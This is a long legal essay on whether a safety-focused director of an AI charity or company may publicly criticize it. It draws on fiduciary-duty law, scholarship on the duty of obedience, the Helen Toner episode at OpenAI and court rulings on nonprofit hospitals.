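# May a safety director publicly criticize the AI organization she oversees?

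## Directors, charitable purposes and public speech: the background

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, co-published a paper that compared the company unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an email quoted by Futurism that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner later said that he then tried to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024).

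OpenAI began as a charity whose stated mission was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and its directors were responsible for holding the company to that mission. A few AI organizations now have a safety director, a board member appointed under the governing documents, or bound by them, to put a safety mission first. Whether she may criticize the organization publicly while she keeps her seat depends partly on whether she owes loyalty to the charitable purpose or to the enterprise. The charitable purpose is the public aim written into a nonprofit's founding documents. The enterprise is the operating organization, with its staff, revenue, reputation and investors. The two loyalties usually require the same conduct, but they can conflict over matters such as public criticism.

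### What a board does

Like many American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, a company's directors manage the business or direct those who do, set its long-term plans, and hire and fire its executives.

Those powers belong to the board as a body. A director can ask questions, argue and vote, but she cannot dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product on her own unless the board has delegated that power to her. A small Delaware case, *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), shows how literally courts take this. The foundation's only director died in 2022. In August 2023, before his widow had been elected a director, she apparently had the foundation give about $80,000 to charities. She later asked the court to date her election back to the day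 of the gifts. Magistrate Wright recommended refusing because that "would be time travel." The attorney general did not object to her as a director, but the foundation had no board to make the gifts on the day they were made.

Each director personally has fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for another person, body or purpose and not for herself. One of these, the duty of care, requires her to inform herself and to decide with the attention a prudent person would give. BoardSource's *What are the Legal Duties of Nonprofit Board Members?* gives missing too many meetings and failing to ask questions about a proposal as examples of a breach. Delaware's courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

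The duty of loyalty obliges her to act in good faith for the organization and not for herself or an outside interest. Both sides of the argument over public criticism can find their text in the State of Delaware's account of it. Directors must "refrain from conduct that injures the corporation," which is roughly Altman's complaint. But the same account has loyalty begin with making sure that the corporation keeps to its charter. For an ordinary company that asks little, because its charter typically allows any lawful business. A charity's charter names a purpose, and a director who thinks her colleagues are drifting from it can say that loyalty is exactly what moves her. (Some authorities put this last idea under a separate duty of obedience.)

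Courts also follow the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest and act with care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. For a dissenting director, the rule mainly protects the colleagues she disagrees with. If they read the safety reports on a new model, debate them and release the model, her objection may be sound and still give a court no grounds to intervene. It is less clear whether the rule would also cover her own remarks to a newspaper, because the rule developed around board decisions.

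### Why a charity has no owners, and who can enforce its purpose

Directors of an ordinary company ultimately serve the interests of the corporation and its stockholders, but a charity has no stockholders. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* reproduces the position of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that writes influential summaries of the law. The Institute's position is that nobody can privately own a charity, that a charity cannot have profit as its purpose, and that its organizational documents must identify a purpose that benefits the public. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) explained for the California Supreme Court that the state also forbids public benefit nonprofits to pay out anything like a dividend or to have a board on which most members are people on the payroll or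 their relatives.

A charity's director must serve the charity's best interests. Cal State LA's *Duties and Liabilities of Trustees*, a summary of the California standard, says, "The best interests of a nonprofit corporation are its charitable purposes." According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Purpose-Driven Board Leadership, Legally Speaking*, keeping the corporation alive is therefore incidental, and a board that can no longer advance the purpose effectively should consider dissolving the corporation, even if it is wealthy.

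Not all practitioners talk this way. BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, tells directors that the law expects loyalty "to the organization first and foremost." Yet Anne Wallestad, writing as BoardSource's chief executive, argued that boards should be loyal to the purpose, since what is best for the purpose is not always best for the organization. Neither statement is law. They show only that a safety director who asks for advice may get either answer, possibly from the same adviser.

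In a private trust, the beneficiaries can watch the trustees and sue them. A charity serves the public at large, so no particular person has standing, the right to bring the case. English law therefore let the Crown's attorney general enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf, and the American states inherited the arrangement. Under the draft restatement excerpted in The ALI Adviser, attorneys general must take their case to a court and may not substitute their judgment for the board's on matters within its discretion. Carlson and Calder (2021), both assistant attorneys general, write in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* that in most states nobody else has the power and standing to intervene. New York's statute, as published by the New York State Senate, gives the attorney general the same status as a charity's members, directors and officers when enforcing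 their rights.

Linda Sugin, a scholar of nonprofit law, notes that directors can sue fellow directors over breaches of duty, while donors and beneficiaries generally cannot. The California Supreme Court settled the point for that state in 1964 in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, where minority trustees accused the majority of diverting the college's assets. California later listed the permitted plaintiffs in its nonprofit code. The list names the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorizes, the corporation itself (or a member suing for it), its officers, its directors and people with a property or contract interest in the assets.

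The reason for including directors was practical. California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion between them, and its attorney general told the court in *Turner* that he could not police them alone. Guerrero repeated the point from *Holt* that an insider is "in the best position to learn about breaches of trust."

That reasoning gives a safety director only limited support. It treats her as a watchdog, which may be how she sees herself, but her remedy is a lawsuit. A critic of her newspaper article can reply that court was a better place to complain. That reply is weaker if she objects to poor judgment rather than a breach of duty, because the business judgment rule would probably end her lawsuit early.

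It may be weaker in Delaware too. Richard Schoon was one of five directors of Troy Corporation, a private company, and owned none of its stock. He believed that the chief executive controlled the other three directors, and he sued on the company's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that he could not bring the suit. Justice Ridgely (2008), in *Schoon v. Smith, et al*, reasoned that stockholders could already bring such a suit, so there was no need to let a director do it. That reasoning does not obviously apply to a charity, which has no stockholders to sue in a director's place, but *Schoon* concerned a business and did not decide the question for charities.

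Outsiders have an even harder time. In May 2026, a jury rejected the best-known recent attempt, Elon Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's change of course (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### How a charity can control a company

A charity may own a business, usually through shares. Shares can carry the right to elect directors, though not always equally. At Troy, one series of stock elected four of the five directors and another elected Schoon. A charity that holds the necessary shares can choose and replace the company's board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, give the Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk as examples of large firms that have outside investors but are controlled by a trust or foundation.

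A contract can also protect a company's social mission. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would control the ice cream maker's board. Unilever ran the finances and operations, but the directors could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission."

Control of this kind is indirect. The charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, while the company's directors owe theirs to the company. If the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This requires more of them than of an ordinary company's directors, but less than of a charity's. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, pointed out in a letter that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the parent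 charity's mission unless the certificate of incorporation gives them one. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the profit-making arm could end up putting the charitable purpose second.

The same people often sit on both the charity's board and the company's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the boards of OpenAI's foundation and of its company as essentially the same. A director who serves on both has two sets of duties whenever she gives an interview, and a criticism that serves the charity's purpose may well hurt the company's stockholders.

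Fried and Reiter call mission directors like her "agents without principals" because investors cannot vote them out and no one else can easily do so. The usual worry is that such directors will give way to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much, and damage both the investors and the mission. They cite the Ben & Jerry's board's 2021 announcement that it would end sales through its Israeli licensee and the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and both were acts of a whole board. A single director who voices an opinion can do far less harm, though Altman's email suggests that he did not think it negligible.

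### Opinion, disclosure and speaking for the organization

People who argue about "public criticism" by a director tend to confuse three different acts. One is giving an opinion on public facts. Suppose a company releases a model along with a safety report, and a director who thinks the testing was inadequate writes an article that goes through the report and says so. Any outsider could have written the same article from the report, though fewer people would have read it.

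Now suppose she adds that the head of testing asked the board for six more weeks and that her colleagues refused. She has revealed nonpublic information, meaning anything she knows only because she sits on the board, including what others said there. Or suppose she signs the article with her title and writes that "we released this too early." She then appears to speak for the organization, and readers may take her statement as an admission by the company.

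A different rule applies to each act. An opinion on public facts raises a question of loyalty, namely whether honest criticism can count as injuring the organization she serves. Disclosure raises a question of confidentiality, and it makes little difference whether her criticism is correct or whether she is criticizing the organization at all. Speaking for the organization raises a question of authority. If the board acts only as a body, a single director cannot announce its position any more than she can sign its contracts. Stating that the views are her own largely resolves the question of authority, but it does not excuse a leak of confidential information.

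Toner's paper seems to count as opinion. According to the summary from CSET, the Georgetown center where she worked, it was a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions credible. The passages that caused the trouble, as The Decoder describes them, dealt with the release of ChatGPT and Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. In the quoted lines, Altman complained about the weight a director's words carry and did not accuse her of leaking anything.

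### What can happen to a director who speaks

"May she?" also has a different answer for each thing that might follow: personal liability, removal, censure or non-renewal.

A court can hold a director personally liable, and order her to pay, only if somebody with standing sues her and shows that she breached a duty. The standard is fairly forgiving. She meets it if she acted in good faith, with reasonable inquiry, and in a way she believed to be in the corporation's best interests. In California, a director who meets that standard owes nothing. Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse directors from damages for breaches of care, though never of loyalty, so a plaintiff would probably have to show a selfish motive or something like the misuse of confidential information. An honest opinion on public facts looks like a poor basis for such a claim. Trustees of a charitable trust face a stricter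 test than directors of a nonprofit corporation, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Parens Patriae, The Business Judgment Rule and Not-for-profit Corporations*.

A director can say something lawful and still lose her seat for it before her term ends. A California court can remove a charity's director only for serious faults such as fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, but her fellow directors may be able to remove her for much less, depending on the bylaws. In Delaware, the board of the Sudan Relief Fund, a charity, voted out a bishop who sat on it. He objected that the other directors had broken both their duties and the bylaws, but the Court of Chancery upheld the vote. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* summarizes the 2014 decision.

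Censure is milder. The board formally reprimands her, but she keeps her seat and her vote. Her colleagues can use a censure to tell the public that she does not speak for them, without having to prove that she broke any law.

The easiest way for a board to remove a director is to not re-elect her. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego, sued her four fellow directors in May 2017 over a settlement with the founder's son. At the board's elections that November, the four nominated and seconded one another. Nobody nominated Turner, who had made it clear that she wanted to stay, and she lost her seat. She called it retaliation. Almost six years later, the California Supreme Court ruled that she could continue the lawsuit even though she was no longer a director, but it did not give her the seat back.

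## Legal texts and scholarship on the duty of obedience

A director who cites the mission to defend her public criticism is relying on the duty of obedience, which requires her to keep the charity to its stated purpose and to the law. Lawyers disagree about how strictly this duty binds a board, and some would abolish it as a separate duty. They have mostly written about boards that sell hospitals or redirect donations, so a safety director who talks to the press has to supply part of the argument herself.

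### From business companies to charities

The duty of obedience began as a rule for business companies. A company once had only the powers that its charter gave it, and any act beyond them was ultra vires ("beyond the powers"). Directors who permitted such an act, or an illegal one, could be personally liable for it. In 1909 a New York court held the directors of an amusement park personally liable for hush money the company had paid to avoid prosecution for opening on Sundays. A leading treatise of 1946 still began its list of directors' duties "First they must be obedient." In *Duty of Obedience*, Palmiter (2011) describes how the duty then faded along with the ultra vires rule, and he found that no Delaware court had ever invoked it for the directors of a business company. In Delaware, the duty is therefore little help to a director who sits only on an AI company's board and not on the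 board of the charity above it.

Charities kept the duty of obedience because their charters name a purpose that directors can abandon. Daniel Kurtz's *Board Liability*, a 1988 guide for nonprofit directors, contains a standard modern statement of the duty. *Let Charitable Directors Direct* (Katz 2005) quotes Kurtz's rule that a board must not depart "in any substantial way" from its organization's particular purposes unless the law allows it. Kurtz compared directors to trustees, who must carry out the wishes of the person who created the trust. The comparison is demanding because a trustee follows one person's instructions long after that person has died, whereas the directors of a charitable corporation can usually rewrite their own founding document.

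Courts in several states have adopted the duty by name. Carrier notes in *Articulating a duty of obedience in the nonprofit sector* that a New York court did so in a 1999 ruling on the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, and that a Georgia court quoted that ruling in 2005. But Palmiter reports that no nonprofit statute specifically mentions a duty of obedience.

A year before Kurtz's book came out, the drafters of the leading model statute had decided against a separate duty of obedience. Section 8.30 of the Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act of 1987 requires directors to act in good faith and do what they "reasonably believe to be in the best interests of the corporation." *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz 2025) reports that more than half the states have adopted the act. The act's drafters took the wording from business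 law to end an old dispute over whether to judge nonprofit directors as trustees or as business directors. They assumed that the duties of care and loyalty already covered whatever was worth keeping in obedience. But the quoted wording does not mention a purpose, so it alone does not make clear whether a director may publicly criticize the corporation when doing so costs it money.

### The American Law Institute's wording

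The American Law Institute began its own work on the subject under the title *Principles of the Law of Nonprofit Organizations*. Its early drafts gave boards broad freedom. Under section 240 of an October 2003 draft, a charitable corporation could change its purpose to another charitable purpose by amending its articles of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The board did not first have to determine "that the current purpose of the charity has failed."

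In a later draft, the Institute's Principles "do not employ the terminology of a duty of obedience," according to a comment to section 300 quoted in *Nonprofit Governance*, an outline for lawyers who advise New York nonprofits. But the drafters kept most of the substance, acknowledging in the same comment that directors must see that the organization uses its assets for its stated purposes and complies with the law. Sugin (2007) criticized the general direction in *Resisting the Corporatization of Nonprofit Governance*. She observed that the Institute had based nonprofit directors' duties on those of business boards, and she saw a wider trend toward audits and financial controls, with less attention to how an organization can be made to pursue its mission.

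The finished Restatement of 2021 is worded differently. Under section 2.02(a), a fiduciary must "act in good faith" and in a manner that she "reasonably believes" will be "in the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes." The model act lacks the phrase "in light of its purposes." Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* reproduces the section without "reasonably," but this makes little difference, because the Institute's explanation of the section requires the belief to be objectively reasonable. A safety director therefore needs not only a sincere belief but also grounds for it that a sensible person in her position could accept.

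The Institute reasons that a charity's fiduciaries owe these duties to its purposes because a charity generally lacks identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce them. The Institute therefore concludes that a charity's best interests "may not be in its perpetuation," since another charity might use the assets better. Aprill and Horwitz add that the charity's governing documents can modify these duties but cannot nullify them. If the Institute is right, a charity could write detailed rules about how its directors should weigh safety, but it could not tell them to disregard its purpose altogether.

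### How tightly should a purpose bind a board?

Katz distinguishes two versions of the duty of obedience. Under the mild version, a board must keep to the purposes in its current articles but may change them by following the required procedure. Under the robust version, it must keep to the original purposes unless they have become impossible, illegal or impracticable.

The difference matters to a director who accuses her colleagues of drifting from the mission. In a charity without voting members, a majority of the directors can typically amend the articles, unless the articles or bylaws require a larger vote. On a board of seven, four directors could then rewrite the statement of purpose that a fifth was quoting against them. She could still argue, perhaps rightly, that the old purpose was better, but under the mild version of the duty she could no longer accuse the board of disobedience.

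Katz wants boards to have this freedom. The robust version of the duty treats a charity's founders, and sometimes its donors, like the creator of a trust, and he thinks its supporters have never adequately justified this. People who want to bind a charity can already create a charitable trust or restrict their gift, while those who would rather let directors respond to new needs can make an unrestricted gift to a charitable corporation. Keeping both forms available spares donors the expense of drafting their own arrangements, which may increase giving. Katz concedes that this works less well for donors who do not know the difference between the two forms. Marion Fremont-Smith, who wrote a treatise on nonprofit governance, similarly thought the duty a poor standard unless it also required directors to meet present needs. Her objection has some force in AI, where a purpose written around one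 kind of technology could be out of date within a few years.

People who want a separate duty worry about a board that is careful and honest but has lost interest in the mission. Sugin wrote, in a passage Palmiter quotes, that without a legal requirement of commitment to the mission, nothing in nonprofit governance law "affirmatively requires directors to strive for charitable goals." Carrier imagines a charity that helps local students pay for college. After its founder dies, rival directors compete for control, and the winners steer the money toward a college they favor. None of them takes any money, so the usual rules against self-dealing may not apply. Carrier argues that a distinct duty would give a court a clear question to decide early in a lawsuit. He also cites Benjamin's *Reinvigorating Nonprofit Directors' Duty of Obedience* (2009) for the point that directors should use the amendment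 procedure before they depart from the charter. Katz could accept that much, since he too expects boards to follow the procedure.

In *Obedience as the foundation of fiduciary duty*, Atkinson argues that the duties of care and loyalty follow from obedience, because a fiduciary acts for someone else, as that person directs. But he does not support the robust version of the duty of obedience. He would abolish, for every kind of charity, what he calls dead hand control, the legally enforceable duty to follow the wishes of people who have died. He would have other charities monitor changes of purpose. A safety director could cite Atkinson for the importance of obedience in general, but not for the claim that she must defend what the founders wanted.

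Sasso, in *Searching for Trust in the Not-for-Profit Boardroom*, wants the law to define obedience as a distinct duty, roughly the nonprofit counterpart of a business director's duty to increase shareholder value, but wants courts to enforce it sparingly. She fears that the threat of liability would damage the trust between directors and executives on which good decisions depend. Most recently, Faul and Kumaran (2026), in *Unruly Boards*, call the separate duty impractical and largely redundant, and propose keeping obedience only as a principle underlying the other duties. The Institute did something similar when it dropped the term and put the purposes into the duty of loyalty.

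These scholars disagree about whether a board may change its organization's purpose and about the proper legal label for the duty, but none of them thinks a board may ignore the organization's current purpose. Their dispute therefore has limited relevance for a director who wants to criticize the organization.

### Directors with a constituency or a second board

*The Principal Problem*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, opens with the complaint that nobody had answered the basic question of whom nonprofit directors owe their duties to. Aprill and Horwitz answer that the principal, meaning the party a fiduciary serves, is "the charity in light of its purposes" for every director, however she got her seat.

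They test this on directors who join a board because of a group they belong to. Many universities reserve a seat for a student. If the student votes as the representative of the students, Aprill and Horwitz argue, she fails in her role, because she owes her loyalty to the university in light of its purposes. She may tell the other trustees what students think, and that is presumably why she is there. But she may have to vote for something that students will hate.

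A safety director is in a similar position. She can bring the views of safety researchers into the boardroom, but she cannot act as their delegate, or as the delegate of a funder or an institute that employs her. Toner wrote the paper as a Georgetown researcher, so her critics could have asked whose purposes she was serving when she compared OpenAI with Anthropic. That would have been a better question than whether the paper embarrassed OpenAI, though she would have had a decent answer, because the paper's subject was close to OpenAI's mission. Aprill and Horwitz's view also implies that a safety director has no wider license to criticize than a colleague who joined the board for her knowledge of accounting.

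Some universities avoid the conflict by letting students speak at board meetings but not vote. At Cooper Union, a college in New York, the student representative attends board meetings but leaves for certain discussions, such as those on personnel. She has no formal vote and must sign a confidentiality agreement, but the minutes record whether she agreed, objected or abstained. A voting director can ask for a similar record of her dissent. This harms the organization much less than a newspaper article does, and it may protect her later if someone asks what she did about her concerns.

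A second board further complicates the duty of obedience. Hospital systems often control local hospitals, and closing a local hospital may serve the system's charitable purpose while defeating the hospital's own. In 2010 a federal court in Rhode Island found that Lifespan, a health care system, owed fiduciary duties to a hospital it controlled through an intermediate company. The hospital held only a minority of the seats on the system's board. The court reasoned that a business parent and its subsidiary share the goal of profit, whereas two charities may have different purposes.

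The difference is even larger between an AI charity and its company, because only the company has investors. In 1998, the federal tax authorities ruled on a similar arrangement, in which nonprofit hospitals put all their operations into joint ventures with businesses. To keep its tax exemption, the nonprofit had to retain majority control of the venture, and any conflict between the charitable purpose and profit had to be resolved in favor of the purpose. That rule applies only to one kind of tax exemption, and Delaware corporate law does not put charitable purpose ahead of profit by default. Palmiter cites two Delaware cases in which the courts rejected the idea that a subsidiary's directors must obey the parent's commands. A director who sits on both boards cannot treat the charity's purpose as binding on the company unless the company's own charter makes it so.

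The usual conflict-of-interest rules also don't help her decide what to say in public. The model acts and the California statute that Aprill and Horwitz discuss cover contracts and other transactions between organizations that share directors. Under these rules, such a director should disclose her position and, in California, stay out of the vote. An interview is not a transaction, so she has to work out the answer from the general duty of loyalty.

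### From a duty to the purpose to a right to criticize

Laid out in steps, the argument for public criticism runs roughly like this:

1. A director owes her loyalty to the charitable purpose.
2. The survival and reputation of the enterprise are not part of that purpose.
3. The organization is acting against the purpose.
4. Public criticism would help to correct this.
5. Therefore, she may criticize the organization in public.

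The Restatement supports the claim about loyalty almost word for word. In a state that follows the model act, the director would also have to argue that a nonprofit's best interests consist of its purposes. The California guidance for trustees states this explicitly, but an opponent in another state could dispute it.

Her claim about survival is the soundest part of the argument. If the best interests of a charity can require its dissolution, then a canceled contract or an angry chief executive cannot by itself show that she was disloyal. Charities whose purpose names an institution are an exception. A charity founded to run one particular hospital cannot easily separate its purpose from the hospital, and the New York court in 1999 faulted the board because it had not shown that the hospital could not survive. A charity founded so that AI will benefit humanity has no such tie to one company.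 The company is a means to that purpose, though it may be an important one, and a conscientious director has to consider whether a less careful competitor would gain from the damage she does.

Her case is weaker when she says the organization is acting against its purpose, because the law leaves it to the board to interpret that purpose. Scovell (2006), in *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, starts from the premise that board decisions need not be unanimous and that reasonable people can differ on most of them. A broad purpose makes such differences likely. Suppose a board votes six to one to release a model that is useful to medical researchers and somewhat useful to people who want to make weapons. Both sides can say they are pursuing the benefit of humanity, and rereading the charter will not settle the disagreement.

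The vote determines what the organization does, but the seventh director need not adopt the majority's view, because the Restatement's duty falls on each fiduciary and depends on her own reasonable belief. She was right to vote no if that was her judgment, and losing does not make the judgment disloyal. Losing does limit what she can fairly claim afterward. She can say that she thinks the board weighed the risks badly. To say that the board has abandoned the mission, she needs firmer grounds, such as the board skipping outside testing that the charter requires before every release. Her claim would then rest on the charter's explicit requirement rather than on her own interpretation of the mission, and she could reasonably reply to her colleagues that they should have amended the charter first.

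The duty of care applies to a director's prediction that public criticism would help. If she has never raised the problem at a meeting, she has little basis for saying that only publicity will work. She should also have some idea of how the article would lead to a safer model, perhaps because customers would demand better tests or the board would reconsider. If outsiders have already made the same criticism, she mainly adds the authority of her position, which may make the criticism more effective and will certainly make it more damaging.

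Even if she is right about all of this, the conclusion follows only if a director may use any means that serves the purpose, and that is plainly false. For example, a director who is convinced that another institute would spend the charity's money better may not wire it there herself. She has duties of care and confidentiality as well as her duty to the purpose, and she has only the authority that the board has given her.

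The duty of obedience can even count against her. Palmiter quotes a 1983 definition under which directors must comply with "the pertinent provisions of the articles, bylaws, and state statutory schemes." If valid bylaws allow only the chair to discuss the organization's affairs with the press, a director who invokes obedience to the mission has to explain why she is not obeying the bylaws. If she answers that the mission ranks higher, she is asking to choose which of the organization's rules bind her, and her colleagues could do the same with the safety rules.

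Another objection is that if a duty to the purpose were enough to authorize public criticism, it would seem to require such criticism in some cases. Directors who lost a vote and kept quiet would then be in breach. None of the scholars discussed here makes that claim.

Criticism is not disloyal merely because it hurts the enterprise. If she uses only public facts, speaks in her own name and breaks no valid rule of the organization, the main charge against her is likely to be disloyalty. The organization's purpose gives her a modest but useful defense against that charge.

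### Does public dispute always harm the charity?

Her opponents can accept that the charity's purpose comes first and still object that the charity pursues it through a board, which works badly when its members quarrel in public. Scovell points out that directors need candid presentations and debate, and often need nonpublic information. An executive who expects to read about a disagreement in the newspaper will tell the board about fewer problems. On this view, public criticism is never in the charity's best interests, even if it is accurate, because it makes the board less able to respond to the problem.

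Sasso concludes that a dispute between the board chair and the artistic director of the Long Wharf Theatre in New Haven hurt everyone involved, the theater most of all. Doug Hughes became artistic director in 1997. He paid off the accumulated deficit and expanded the season from five plays to eight, and one of his productions moved to New York, where it won a Pulitzer Prize. The chair, Barbara Pearce, was an exceptional fundraiser, but the two could not agree on who was in charge. In 2001 Hughes asked the board for Pearce's resignation, the board backed her, and he resigned. The New York Times put the story on the front page of its arts section, and the theater had to look for a new leader amid the bad publicity.

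This is weaker evidence against public criticism than it first appears. Hughes was an executive, not a director, and the relationship had been deteriorating for years before newspapers reported on it. The two fought over control, and neither seems to have accused the other of abandoning the theater's mission, so there was no benefit to the mission to offset the damage.

The word "always" is also hard to defend. If closing a charity can be in its best interests, then a month of bad press can be too. Imagine a charity that runs children's homes. A published inspection report lists many fire hazards in one home, but most of the directors refuse to pay for repairs. A director who draws public attention to the report will probably cost the charity some donations, but she may also get the home repaired. It would be odd to call her disloyal to an organization that exists for the children.

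Still, the comparison with dissolution is limited, because a board that dissolves a charity decides together after weighing the harms, while a director who publishes an article imposes them on colleagues who may have voted against her. The worry that public criticism will discourage candor is especially serious for a safety director, who depends on engineers to tell the board when a test goes badly. But they have little reason to stop doing so if she writes only about what the organization has already published.

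## Court rulings on boards accused of abandoning their purpose

Judges have ruled several times on whether a charity's board had abandoned the charity's purpose, mostly in disputes over hospitals. None of these disputes involved a director who went to the newspapers, but the judges had to decide how much a purpose binds a board and who may complain when the board departs from it. A safety director needs to know both before she accuses her colleagues of departing from their organization's purpose.

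### The sale of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital

The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869, ranked among the best specialty hospitals in the United States. In October 1998 nearly all of its doctors sent the board a confidential memorandum describing a crisis at the hospital and asking for an independent review. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, called it "a bad document, a dangerous document" and pressed the head of plastic surgery to have it withdrawn. When the surgeon refused, Herkness told him that if the doctors gave him a hard time he would sell the hospital. Herkness later testified that he did not recall anything about selling.

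Twenty doctors took their concerns to a board meeting that December. The staff's notes filled 26 single-spaced pages, but the official minutes were one page long and left out what the doctors had said. The board's secretary, a corporate lawyer, testified that one manages to keep minutes "sanitized." A director who relies on the minutes to record her dissent therefore has reason to read them before the board approves them.

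In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center, made an unexpected bid for the whole hospital. The board hired an investment bank and promised it 1 percent of the value of any deal, a fee that two directors did not know about. In February the nine directors at a meeting voted unanimously to sell, and in May the board accepted $41 million from the cancer center and a property developer in a deal that would close the hospital. The board meant to spend the money on outpatient centers in poor neighborhoods, a plan that nobody had studied. That summer two hospital groups, Continuum and Lenox Hill, offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum would have covered the hospital's losses for five years, but it wanted the directors to resign. The board went ahead with the sale.

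In 1999, a New York charity that wanted to sell substantially all of its assets had to show a court that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote its purposes. Justice Fried refused permission on both grounds in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*. The price might have been fair for the land, but the board had put no value on the working hospital or its name. Fried also wrote that the duty of obedience requires a board to try first to preserve the original mission, and that turning away from it should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort." The board had instead decided to sell before it found a new mission to fund with the proceeds.

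He added that "the Board has no independent vitality," and that the directors seemed to have confused preserving the hospital with preserving the board. This strongly supports the view that a charity's leaders have no claim to loyalty apart from its purpose. It gives weaker support to putting the purpose above the enterprise, because running the hospital was the purpose, and Fried protected both from the board. A safety director may have to make the harder argument that the purpose requires a smaller or slower enterprise.

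Fried was also a trial judge applying a statute about sales. He did not order any director to pay, and he had no dissenter's conduct to assess because the February vote had been unanimous. Becker's ASC's *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives* notes that the case was unusual because the board had failed to obey its purpose, while other boards had been faulted over price or self-dealing. That is broadly right, although the bank's fee clearly troubled Fried.

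Publicity had a large part in the outcome. On April 25, 1999, The New York Times reported that the hospital was for sale. The attorney general's office, which would oppose the sale, learned of the decision from that article and wrote to the hospital two days later. Continuum's chairman had let the matter drop when the hospital's lawyer told him that talks with another hospital were far along. He returned to it after reading the same article, and Continuum became one of the bidders who showed that the hospital could survive. If a director had been the source, she would have leaked a confidential decision, and nothing in the ruling would have excused her. Still, the episode shows that publicity can help a charity.

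The hospital's future remained unsettled after the victory. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that the hospital and its doctors had to consider half a dozen interested purchasers. A commission later recommended that Lenox Hill turn the hospital into an outpatient facility, according to The New York Sun's *Scramble Is On For Real Estate Of Hospitals*.

### When the new purpose is a good one too

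A board that changes course can usually point to a worthwhile new purpose. In 1971 the Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased its building to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent that would rise to $1 million a year. The hospital planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected, and a California appeals court agreed with him in 1977.

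In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, Presiding Justice Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of the money, but he had to decide whether the articles of incorporation authorized it. The articles described a hospital and never mentioned clinics. The corporation had run a hospital since 1927, had told the tax authorities that this was its business, and had raised money from the public for it. It could do many other things as well, but if it stopped running a hospital, it could not keep the assets, which would go to the successors listed in the articles.

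The same board had agreed to pay $200 a month to each of the 129 sisters over 70 in the religious order that had long worked at the hospital, including sisters who had never worked there themselves. The trial judge found that the order had made its claim in good faith but had no reasonable basis for it, and Kaus agreed that the payments were invalid. The ruling is relevant to a director with ties to an outside institute because the payments were invalid even though the hospital's directors were apparently sincere.

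Massachusetts judges gave boards more freedom to change a charity's purpose. The Hahnemann Hospital, founded to practice homeopathy, wanted to sell its assets to a for-profit company and become a grant-making body. In September 1985 its board added new purposes to its articles, including "any activity that promotes the health of the general public." The attorney general argued that an amendment had to further the charity's dominant purpose, writing that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection.

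In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), Justice Abrams found no such limit in the statute on amendments, but she ruled that the board could not spend earlier gifts on the broad new purpose. The hospital had been built with money from a trust created by Mary Ida Converse, and it had promised in its bylaws never to depart from the trust's terms. Donors who gave before the amendment could rely on that promise. The ruling is narrow, because Abrams called the hospital's connection to the trust unique, and the court neither approved nor disapproved the sale. The state later passed a law requiring charities to notify the attorney general before they sell substantially all their property and materially change what they do.

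Even after a valid amendment, a dissenter at a charity like Hahnemann could ask which money the board was spending. That question is easier to raise in court or in public than a general complaint that the organization has abandoned its purpose.

### How much judges leave to the board

The most relevant decision for a Delaware charity involved a family dispute over the F.M. Kirby Foundation. Its directors were four siblings, and its charter let its "members" elect the board. By the 1980s one brother, Fred, was the only member. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. When he told his siblings two years later, they tried to replace the new members by amending the bylaws. Fred's family then voted his siblings off the board and took their seats. His siblings sued, and the attorney general joined them.

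In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Justice Walsh (1991) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that Fred Kirby had concealed his actions and tightened his family's control of the foundation. The court nevertheless found no breach of duty, because the charter allowed his actions and they had not impaired the foundation's work. Walsh wrote that a court cannot second-guess "facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries" any more than it can question business judgment. But the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." They have no power to do anything that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat to those goals" or jeopardizes the assets.

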